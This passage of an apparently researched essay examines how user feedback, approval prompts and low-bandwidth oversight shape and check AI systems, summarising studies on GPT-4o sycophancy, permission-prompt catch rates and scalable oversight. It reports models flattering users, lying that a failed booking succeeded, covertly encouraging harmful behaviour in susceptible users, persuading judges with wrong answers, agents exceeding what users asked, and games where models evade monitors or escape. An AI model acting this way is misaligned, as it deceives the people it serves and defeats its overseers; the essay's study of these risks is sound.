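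P[Love] also gave low scores to justified refusals, since people seldom add a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. Filtering the training data with a safety classifier barely helped, so the researchers relied on the separate safety reward to prevent harmful answers. To stop the goodbyes, they suggest counting hearts only when an answer also scores high on helpfulness, so that hearts couldn't outweigh the annotators' judgement.

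### Thumbs up for a sycophantic model

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI didn't publish a test that separated the effect of the new reward from that of the other changes, such as those to the model's memory of past conversations.

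Before the release, automatic tests looked good, and users in A/B tests seemed to like the new model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no pre-release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B tests included thumbs-up rates, the same kind of signal that OpenAI had just trained on. If people click thumbs up on flattery, training makes the model more flattering and the test then records an improvement. Testing more users would have measured the same thing more precisely. The testers were few and had no numbers, but they judged the model by how OpenAI thought it should behave. OpenAI has since said that it will block a release over concerns like theirs even when the A/B tests look good.

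In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". People rate an answer right after reading it, before they know the results of following it.

### Manipulation in simulations and in real conversations

A few months earlier, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had warned of this risk in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down signals from simulated users. In one scenario, a user asked the model to book a ticket but couldn't see that the booking tool had failed. Users tended to give negative feedback when the model admitted the error, and the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

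In another scenario, the model acted as a therapist. Only 2% of the users rewarded it for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug use, but it learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage them, while behaving normally with everyone else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data sometimes backfired. For instance, it stopped the lies about bookings, but the trained model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

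These were small models, and the researchers wrote the susceptibility into the simulated users. Simulated users may also reward flattery more readily than people do. In *PRISM-X*, real people were less sycophantic than the models they talked to, whereas simulated users were more sycophantic than the models from their first reply.

Later evidence from real users supports the same conclusion, though less dramatically. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that they could lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't their own or act against their values. Severe risks were rare. The most common, the risk of false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

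In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe risk to the user got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The people who rate conversations may not be typical, and the study doesn't show that training on ratings caused the problem. Some users who had sent messages written by Claude later regretted it and said the words weren't really theirs. Their later judgement conflicted with their own reaction at the time, and no overseer had disagreed with them.

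### When more data helps

Random errors in user feedback tend to cancel out when many users' signals are combined. If each user's choice between two answers is right 60% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of about 130 users is right 99% of the time. A product with millions of users can learn from signals that would be useless individually. This is why Cursor needs large batches of data to see progress with Composer, and why Meta needed millions of prompts to detect a change in heart reactions, which are rare.

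When feedback has a systematic error, collecting more of it makes the wrong result more certain. Suppose an honest answer would serve people better than a flattering one, but 55% of users prefer the flattering one. A single randomly chosen user will prefer the honest answer 45% of the time. A majority of 101 users will prefer it only 16% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 less than once in 1,000.

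For the shop, suppose clerks accept 97% of the letters, but 5% of all letters are among those they accept despite a wrong deadline. The true share of good letters is then 92%. If the shop uses the accept rate to estimate it, the expected squared error is

gap² + p · (1 − p) / n

where the gap is 5 percentage points, p is the accept rate and n is the number of letters. With 100 letters, the random part of the error is about 1.7 points, and with 10,000 it is 0.17. The gap is 5 points in both cases.

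Training can also widen the gap between what people accept and what serves them well, because a model trained for acceptance will learn to produce outputs that people accept for the wrong reasons. The goodbyes on Meta AI were rare until Meta trained on heart reactions. ImplicitRM corrects for bias in who reacts, but not for people accepting outputs that serve them badly.

The gap between acceptance and quality depends on what the user can see and what she cares about. A programmer usually knows what she was about to type, so she can tell at a glance whether a short suggestion matches it. Acceptance is much weaker evidence about actions the user can't see, such as a failed booking, or about harm that comes later or falls on someone else.

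The shop can measure the gap by having a supervisor check a random sample of accepted letters against the appeal rule. A sample of 400 is enough to estimate an error rate of around 5% to within about two percentage points, whether the shop sends ten thousand letters a year or ten million. But each update changes the letters, so the shop would need a new sample each time. At a minute per letter, the supervisor would need nearly seven hours to check each sample, and Cursor releases new versions of Composer less than seven hours apart.

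## How often people catch a dangerous action when asked to approve it

A supervisor who checks a sample of accepted letters finds faults only after the letters have gone out. That is too late for some actions, such as deleting a database. Many AI agents therefore require a user's approval before taking such actions. For example, a coding agent can display a command in an approval prompt and wait for the programmer to answer yes or no before running it.

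Approving an action is the narrowest form of oversight, since the user sends back at most one bit and sees little, often a single line of code. As a corrector, she wants the agent to finish her task, but as an overseer, she also has to judge whether the command is safe. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users have to check an agent's choices and foresee their consequences while pursuing their own goals.

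### One dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how often people notice a dangerous command. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, whatever the tester answered.

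Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic also gave the same commands to a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow a command. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%, and did equally well in long sessions.

The testers would have added little to the classifier. They refused only six of the 116 commands it allowed, so together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently also harder for people to recognise as dangerous.

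People who face many prompts may stop reading them closely, which researchers call approval fatigue. The drop from 17% to 5% fits this explanation, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random. Testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models how reviewers tire, but it simulates the fatigue curve and leaves a study with real reviewers to future work.

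In everyday use, people approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported an earlier figure of 93%. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were safe, so neither figure proves that users are careless. The rise could mean that the agent improved or that its users became less careful.

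Many users turn off some or all approval prompts. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming people's files and found that automatic approval had contributed to the harm in 80 of them.

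### What a yes or a no adds

Bayes' rule gives the odds that a command is dangerous once the user has answered:

odds after = odds before · P(answer if dangerous) / P(answer if safe)

If users approve 97% of safe commands and 86.4% of dangerous ones, the odds that a command is dangerous are about 0.89 times the overall odds among approved commands (0.864/0.97) and about 4.5 times the overall odds among rejected ones (0.136/0.03). If one command in 1,000 is dangerous overall, about 0.9 in 1,000 approved commands and 4.5 in 1,000 rejected commands would be dangerous, so more than 99% of the rejected commands would be safe.

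This is only an illustration, because it combines two populations. The 97% comes from Claude Code users doing their own work and covers all commands, while the 86.4% comes from paid testers. Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused safe commands. If they refused 1% of them, a rejection would multiply the odds that a command is dangerous by 13.6, and if they refused 10%, by only 1.4. An approval would multiply those odds by 0.87 in the first case and 0.96 in the second, so approval from these testers provides almost no reassurance either way.

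### How far to trust the experiment

Anthropic published the experiment to justify a change to its product. In auto mode, the classifier reviews commands in place of the user. Claude Code has started in this mode on every plan since version 2.1.283, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). The company therefore had a reason to want manual review to do badly. Its post doesn't list the dangerous commands, so readers can't judge how obvious they were or how closely they matched the kinds of command the classifier was built to block.

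The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command deleted it. Their expertise is also unclear. Anthropic calls them professional testers, but a chart caption reproduced by Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, describes them as paid developers. Someone who can't read shell commands might approve a dangerous one even after looking at it carefully.

A high catch rate also means little without the false alarm rate, since anyone can catch every dangerous command by refusing everything. Anthropic reported that an earlier version of the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions, but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

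In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A user who reads the approval prompt can judge this better because she knows what she meant. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who review every action carefully.

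The company also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This supports the experiment's result, but people chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work, and the harm was graded by a model.

### What other researchers found

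Developers' own accounts also suggest that many permission prompts get little attention. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handle permission requests. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, but this gap could easily be due to chance. It was 70% among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents and 43% among those who hadn't, and a difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how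 much the developers used agents.

Surveys of people's approval habits can't establish how many dangerous actions they miss. Approving a familiar, harmless command without reading it closely may be sensible, and people may misremember their habits.

Two experiments found much higher catch rates than Anthropic did. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. The study took them about 11 minutes on average. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve or block each action blocked these seven 59.6% of the time and approved the actions the task required 94.1% of the time.

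Some of the unrequested actions were mild, though. Thirty of the 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which they may have found helpful. Only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Yan classified actions by whether they belonged to the assigned task, so some approvals may reflect different standards rather than inattention.

Another 35 people first set rules for four types of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules. When prompted, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the group that was asked about every action. The prompts included 56 actions that people had earlier said the assistant should never take, and they approved 24 of these, so people's approvals can contradict their own earlier judgement. The comparison between the groups is less certain, because the rules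 determined which actions people saw.

The second experiment tested whether a better prompt helps. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, a user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, but the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient and the file name both look fine, so the user can't tell from the request alone that it breaks her rule.

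Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt. The first was a short description of the action, and the second added the exact details, such as the file and recipient. The third also included the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the log but stated the consequence in one sentence, for example that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows.

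The table applies Bayes' rule to both experiments. Here, unlike in the earlier illustration, the same people judged the safe and unsafe actions.

| Prompt | Unsafe approved | Safe approved | A yes multiplies the odds by | A no multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan, plain description | 40% | 94% | 0.43 | 10.1 |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 55% | 92% | 0.60 | 5.4 |
| Same study, exact details | 43% | 90% | 0.48 | 5.7 |
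| Same study, instructions and log | 33% | 88% | 0.37 | 5.4 |
| Same study, consequence in one sentence | 24% | 86% | 0.28 | 5.4 |

Better prompts made an approval a more reliable sign that a request was safe, but hardly changed how reliably a refusal indicated an unsafe one, because people who refused more unsafe requests also refused more safe ones. Most of the improvement came from giving people the information at all. The extra benefit of stating the consequence in one sentence is uncertain, since the 95% interval runs from 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to four points more. The one-sentence version didn't help when the violation depended on several linked steps; people approved seven of 30 such requests with either version.

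These results don't necessarily contradict Anthropic's. The participants' only task was to supervise the agent, they each made only 12 or 18 decisions, and a large share of the actions were unsafe. Anthropic's testers were in the middle of other work and saw one dangerous command in the whole session. The prompts and the kinds of danger also differed, so we can't attribute the gap to attention alone.

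### Why people reject more plans than commands

Claude Code can also propose a plan before it starts a task. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, which Anthropic treats as a sign that people examine plans more closely. A plan describes the whole task in ordinary language, so users can compare it with what they wanted. Users' decisions on plans are also harder to predict, with an entropy of about 0.96 bits, compared with 0.19 bits for permission requests.

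But those bits may mostly reflect taste. A user might reject a plan because it is too complicated or because reading it gave her a better idea. When Wu and colleagues asked developers why they interrupt an agent, 65% said it had misunderstood the task, 54% said it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. The 39% therefore doesn't measure how often people catch dangerous actions. To measure that, researchers would have to plant a dangerous step in some of the plans and count how many people reject the plan because of it.

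Even after a person approves a good plan, a later command can be unsafe. For example, the command that carries out a plan to remove old build files may delete other files too.

### When a yes or no is informative

People have more reason to read a prompt if they rarely see one. Suppose an agent runs 10,000 commands, of which ten are dangerous. If users had to approve every command, then at the rates from the Bayes example they would stop one or two of the ten and reject about 300 safe commands. If the earlier version of Anthropic's classifier screened the commands first and users saw only what it flagged, they would get about 48 prompts, about eight of them for dangerous commands. Volunteers in the study by Hossain and colleagues typically took 33 seconds to judge a request when its consequence was stated in one sentence. At that speed, reading all 10,000 prompts would take 92 hours, while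 reading 48 would take less than half an hour. But about two dangerous commands would run without anyone seeing them.

The user also has to recognize that an action is dangerous. About 77% of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues said they look more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. That extra attention helps only if the prompt shows the danger, and a request to send report.csv to an approved auditor looks harmless.

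Finally, the prompt has to give a person enough information to judge the action. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean", a standard command for removing build files. What it deletes depends on a separate file in the project, so the same command can be harmless in one project and erase all the source code in another. Even an expert can't tell which will happen from the command alone. The paper's system first runs the command in an isolated copy of the project and reports which files changed. In the paper's tests, a second model decides whether to approve the command, but a person could also use such a report.

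A clerk asked only whether to send the 50 refund letters wouldn't see the appeal deadline. If the prompt also included the 14 days customers have to appeal, a clerk who knows the rule could catch the mistake.

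## Overseeing a model through small questions

An approval prompt shows the overseer very little and lets her send back very little, but a designer can limit either one alone. A supervisor might read a whole refund letter and press one of two buttons, or see only a single number and write a page about it. Some researchers want to limit what the overseer sees, to protect her from manipulation, while others want to limit what she sends back, so that someone without expertise can steer a model by answering small questions.

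### An overseer who reads almost nothing

Paul Christiano, first author of the Atari experiments, proposed a training method called iterated distillation and amplification. In the amplification step, an overseer answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones and giving those to assistants, thought of as copies of herself. In the distillation step, developers train a model to give the same answers directly. That model becomes the assistant in the next round, so each round can handle harder questions.

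Saunders (2018) pointed out in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* that people discussing the method had two kinds of overseer in mind. A high-bandwidth overseer spends between 15 minutes and a day reading whatever she receives. A low-bandwidth overseer may read only inputs from a small, fixed set. She can pass longer material to other copies of herself, but she can't look at it.

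Suppose a low-bandwidth supervisor wants to know whether a refund letter follows the appeal rule. She asks one copy of herself for the number of days in the letter and another for the number in the rule. Those copies divide the texts among more copies, until each reads only a few words. Someone then compares the letter's 14 days with the rule's 30, though no one has read the whole letter.

The restriction is meant to stop attacks, Christiano's term in *Universality and security amplification* for a series of messages that makes a cooperative agent stop cooperating. A clever argument or a blackmail threat might do this to a person. Adding more copies of that person helps with random lapses, since the others can outvote one that goes wrong by chance, but it doesn't help with attacks, because the same messages would work on all of them. Christiano hopes that every attack on a careful person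 has to be fairly complicated. If so, someone who reads only simple inputs will never see one.

He defines the complexity of a question Q as

k(Q) = −log μ(Q)

where μ(Q) is the probability that someone picking questions at random would come up with Q. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ random questions wouldn't contain an attack, and fairly unsafe with 10³⁰. In bits, these limits are about 27 and 100. Saunders translates them into 10 to 38 words of typical English, or 6 to 24 pixels of a greyscale image. The sentence with the appeal deadline would fit, but a letter of 200 words wouldn't.

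The lower limit comes from a rough estimate of how much testing people can do. One person who writes a question every 30 seconds produces about 200,000 a year, and ten people produce two million. Christiano suspects that people looking for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would. In a year, ten people could then find as many attacks as 20 million to 2 billion random questions would. That multiplier is a guess, and his essay proposes the search but doesn't report any results from one.

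Splitting a question also has to make it simpler. Christiano assumes that half of all random questions come up as parts of other questions. If each question splits into N parts, a part is then simpler than the whole as long as no one can guess the whole from the part with more than a 1 in 2N chance of being right. With 16 parts the limit is 1 in 32, so each part has to leave out about five bits of information. "Is 14 the same as 30?" is well within the limit, because it could be part of thousands of different questions. Christiano expects someone to find a better definition of complexity than his.

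### Replacing the overseer with a table

If the overseer can receive only a limited number of different inputs, somebody could write down her answer to each one and use the list in her place. Saunders concludes that a lookup table, consulted many times, could do anything a low-bandwidth overseer can. At 30 seconds per answer, filling a table with 10⁸ entries would take about 400 years of one person's working time, which is expensive but possible for a large organisation.

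The table contains only answers to tiny questions, so any skill beyond answering them has to come from how the system splits up the task. People would first have to work out how to reason explicitly, and the model would learn from that. Christiano sees this as an advantage because a small table that could support any amount of reasoning would be much easier to analyse than a person.

People also know things that they can't explain. Christiano credits Wei Dai, a frequent commenter on the method, with the example of translation. Someone who learned French from thousands of examples can translate a sentence but can't say how, so she can't divide the work among people who each see two words. If the work were split anyway, the translations would get worse, and with enough splitting the system might only be able to recommend a dictionary. Dai made the same argument about understanding what a user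 wants, and expected that learning it in small pieces would produce an overseer who takes everything too literally. Tone may be similar. A clerk notices that a letter is cold when she reads all of it, but might not if she saw only ten words at a time.

Christiano accepts that the overseer would lose some abilities. He suggests that the system could learn to use outside help, such as human translators, though he acknowledges that this brings its own risks. In a passage that Saunders quotes, Christiano describes three rounds of a game in which two debaters disagree about what an image shows. They break their claims into smaller ones until they disagree about a single pixel, which is the only one the judge may look at. Christiano believed that the honest debater could win quite easily. Three informal rounds are weak evidence, and it isn't obvious what the equivalent of a pixel would be for a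 letter's tone.

A series of individually harmless questions can also lead to a harmful plan. In an example that both essays use, an overseer splits "What does the user want me to do?" into "What are the user's values?" and "Which action is best according to those values?" Together, these questions produce an action optimised for an imperfect description of the user's values. This is the same problem as reward hacking, and nobody who saw only one of the questions would notice it.

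Hubinger, another safety researcher, wrote in a later online discussion that a low-bandwidth overseer seemed unlikely to be competitive. He meant that systems built this way would probably be less capable than those built without the restriction, so developers would have a reason not to use them. He preferred to filter out strange inputs. Saunders also became more nervous about the method once he understood that the overseer was meant to be a low-bandwidth one.

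### Choosing and ranking instead of writing

Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, narrow what the person sends back. Their example is someone who wants a website but isn't a programmer. She can write "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform", but she can't list everything a professional would specify, and she can't check the finished code. The system therefore asks her questions before anyone builds the site:

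1. A model splits the request into a tree of topics. The five main branches are the product overview, core functions, general requirements such as security, business rules and the design of the user experience.
2. For each topic, the model asks questions that the user answers by selecting or ranking options. She can also say that she doesn't care or doesn't know.
3. The model summarises her answers and revises the remaining topics to fit them.
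4. When no topics are left, a model writes a requirements document, which a coding model can use to build the site.

One user decided that guests could use every feature as long as the site marked their uploads, and the model added a topic about managing those marks. Another user didn't know how the site should moderate reviews, so the model generated a simpler question about whether a relaxed atmosphere or strict safety mattered more.

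The researchers tested the system with sandwiching, a method that Cotra described in 2021 and Bowman and colleagues tried in 2022. A non-expert steers a model more capable than she is, and experts score the result. The method is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between the non-expert's and the experts'. It lets researchers measure how well weak oversight works while experts can still tell good work from bad.

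Models filled nearly all the roles in this study. A language model wrote a target document for each of 37 real websites, based on the site's contents and other public information. DeepSeek R1 received the target document in its prompt and played the non-expert. A third model, Qwen3, checked how many of the target's requirements appeared in the final document.

### How much the questions helped

The table shows the average share of requirements that the final documents met. In the first column of results, a coding tool received only the opening request. In the second, the simulated user and the model talked freely.

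| Model writing the document | No questions | Free dialogue | Question tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 50% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 57% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46% | 36% | 55% |

All three models did best with the question tree, but the size of the gain depends on the comparison. The paper's headline improvement of 54% is Gemini's relative gain over free dialogue, and Gemini did worse with free dialogue than with no dialogue. Compared with no dialogue, the tree added nine points for Gemini and only two for Claude.

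The GPT-5 result for free dialogue may contain an error. Its scores on the document's five sections average 57%, not the reported 50%, and Zhou and colleagues give one of those scores as 68% in one place and 58% in another. Depending on which score is right, GPT-5's gain over free dialogue would be 10 or 12 points instead of 17.

The researchers added the system's parts one at a time to see which helped, using GPT-5 and two sections of the document. For core functions, free dialogue scored 58%, and switching to selection and ranking raised the score to 62%. Letting a smaller model, o4-mini, revise the tree after each answer raised it to 74%, and using GPT-5 for the revisions raised it to 76%. Most of the gain therefore came from using earlier answers to choose later questions. However, free dialogue has two conflicting scores for this section. If the correct one is 68%, switching to easier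 questions alone lowered the score.

The documents are only plans, so the researchers also had Claude Opus 4.5 build websites from them. They compared sites based on the question tree with sites based on no questions:

| Judge | No questions | Question tree | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34% | 66% | 32 points |
| People | 45% | 52% | 7 points |

The model that scored the sites had also built them. People scored only the sites that ran, so they and the model may have scored different sets, which could explain part of the gap. Zhou and colleagues defend automatic scoring by showing that three language models mostly agreed about the documents, but the models could still differ from people. The seven-point gain better indicates what a user of the site would notice.

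The simulated user, DeepSeek R1, is another reason for caution. It has the whole target in its prompt, so it can recognise the right option whenever it appears, while someone planning her first website may never have thought about review moderation and may choose whatever sounds sensible. When human annotators agreed on an answer, DeepSeek R1 did give the same one 68% of the time, close to the 72% rate at which the annotators agreed with each other. Claude and GPT-5 were unsuitable for the role because their responses didn't acknowledge gaps in knowledge, even when they were told to play a non-expert.

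Only one real person tried the system, on ten websites. The scores rose as this user answered more questions, but the researchers supplied the requirements, so the user was also playing a role.

### Training the model to ask better questions

Zhou and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, to ask the questions. In one version, the model lost points whenever the simulated user answered "don't care", so no expert had to score the result. In the other, it also earned points when its questions brought the document closer to the target. Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5 then wrote the final documents.

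| Reward used in training | Document by Gemini | Document by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 62% |
| User's reactions | 54% | 63% |
| User's reactions and expert score | 56% | 66% |

The researchers call the user-only result exciting, because it suggests that non-experts can improve a stronger model just by reacting to its questions. But the gain was only about one point, and with Gemini, the scores fell on two of the three sections that the model hadn't practised on. Most of the improvement came from the expert score, which in this experiment required the target document, and nobody would have that document with a real user.

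Penalising the model when a user answers "don't care" could also teach it to avoid questions that an overseer would want it to ask. Suppose a clerk is setting up a program that writes refund letters. She cares about the tone but not the appeal period, which another department handles. Her supervisor would consider the appeal period the most important thing to ask about, but if the model asks the clerk, she answers "don't care" and the model loses points. After enough training, it might stop asking and have to guess the number of days.

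### Who sets the options

Forty choices among four options carry at most 80 bits of information, so the model supplies nearly all of a requirements document that can run to thousands of words. It can do this because websites have much in common. Claude met 60% of the requirements after reading a single request, apparently by guessing what a site of that kind would need.

An example from Zhou and colleagues shows how much the model adds to a user's answer. Given a question that offered Alipay, Apple Pay and credit cards, the user chose Alipay. The final document listed all three and added WeChat Pay and payment on delivery. The researchers present this as a good balance between the user's preference and the model's expertise. It probably is for an online shop, but the user chose only one of the five payment methods.

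In another example, the real user wanted a tool that checks how fast a website loads. The first questions used terms the user didn't understand, such as "time to first byte", so the model simplified the questions and marked one option in each as recommended. The user accepted two of the three recommendations. The target also included a command-line tool and a way for other programs to connect to the service. The final document left out both, and neither appears among the options in the printed part of the conversation.

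When a user accepts a recommendation without understanding it, the model has made the decision, even though it is recorded as the user's. If recommended options are wrong 5% of the time and a user accepts them without checking in 32 of 40 questions, we should expect one or two errors that look like the user's own choices.

For the refund letters, a model might ask the clerk whether to state the 14-day deadline at the top, at the end or in bold. The correct deadline is 30 days, so every option gives customers the wrong deadline, even if she answers honestly and carefully. If she edited the letter herself, she could change 14 to 30. Some questions in the study had an "other" option, which would also let her make that correction, but only if she knows that 14 is wrong.

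A model that is biased, rather than mistaken, has more ways to influence the result. It writes the pros and cons of each option, recommends one and selects the topics to raise. A model biased towards short letters could ask early on whether the clerk wants letters to be "concise" or "lengthy". If she picks "concise", it could drop the topic of appeal rights as unnecessary detail. Zhou and colleagues warn that the system can build on an early misunderstanding and settle on the wrong goal. They also say the system isn't intended for safety-critical uses.

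### When judges can't check the answer

If people can't check a model's work, training the model on their approval may teach it to persuade them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long story or solved a programming problem. After RLHF, the models' answers were more convincing but no more accurate. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% for the story questions and 18.3% for the programming problems.

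Later work weakened this result. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examined the original code. It found that the training program cut the stories so short that, for 86–88% of the questions, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to work out the answer. The reward model wasn't given the story, so it could only reward arguments that sounded right.

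Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and made a few smaller changes. Training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they used the new model but cut the stories again, it learned little, though its accuracy didn't fall during training. They repeated only one of the original settings and didn't repeat the study with people, so we don't know how often people would accept the new model's wrong answers. They agree that training on human feedback can create a reason to mislead people.

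*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, includes the original researchers' reply. They say they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, because real people don't have time to check long documents either. This reasonably describes many overseers, although their paper had presented the set-up as ordinary RLHF. Their reason doesn't justify hiding most of the story from the model that had to answer.

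Showing a low-bandwidth overseer less text gives an attacker less room to manipulate her, but it can also hide the evidence she needs. In the story experiment, the reward model was given a persuasive argument without the story that would have exposed it. Christiano's method avoids this problem only if other copies of the overseer check the rest of the material and report accurately.

### Having other models check the questions

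One way to address worries about who sets the options is to have a second model review them. It could check the options against the appeal rule, find that 30 days is missing, and add it. It could also write its own list of topics from the same request, so a person could see what the first model left out. This should work well against ordinary mistakes if the second model has the right documents. It would help less if both models had learned the same false rule.

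Checking is harder when the first model is more capable and is trying to get something past the checker. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studied this using games between language models, in which a "Guard" tries to catch or stop a "Houdini" that is trying to get around it. Each model has an Elo rating for each role, and the gap between the Guard's rating and the Houdini's gives the Guard's chance of winning.

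They then measured how the ratings in each game rose with a model's general ability, using its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, as the measure of ability. These trends let them estimate what would happen if the Houdini were 400 points ahead in general ability.

| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | pick the right side after hearing two debaters | 51.7% |
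| Mafia | find one hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | spot hidden behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

The result for debate is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. In the other games, the Guard succeeded in about one in ten cases.

These estimates already allow for oversight in several steps. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model and checks the next. Smaller gaps between models make each step easier, but every step has to succeed. If each of three steps has an 80% chance of success, the chance that all three succeed is 51%. For each game, Engels and colleagues used the number of steps that gave the best result.

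Some trends were more hopeful. In debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters had no clear advantage. In Backdoor Code, stronger models were better at writing working backdoors, but those backdoors weren't harder to spot.

The percentages assume that the steps are independent and that the trends continue in a straight line. The models tried to deceive only because they were prompted to, and the games were much simpler than real oversight. No people took part as overseers, and the models are now more than a year old. The study is more useful for showing that success varies with the task than for estimating the chance that a particular check will work.

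None of the four games involved looking for a missing option, which may be easier or harder than finding a backdoor. The checker has a simple comparison to make if it is given the appeal rule, but it has no list to compare against if it must think of every topic a shop might have forgotten.

The supervisor could also write the most important questions herself. She could require the program to ask "How many days do customers have to appeal?" and have the clerk type a number, which another program would compare with the rule. The clerk's answer would still be short, but the model wouldn't control what the clerk could say. This works only for topics the supervisor thinks of in advance.

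Researchers could test the remaining risk by having the model leave the right option out of some questions on purpose. They would count how often users chose "other", how often users accepted a wrong recommendation, and how often a checking model detected the omission. Zhou and colleagues' experiments don't measure this risk, because their model was meant to help.
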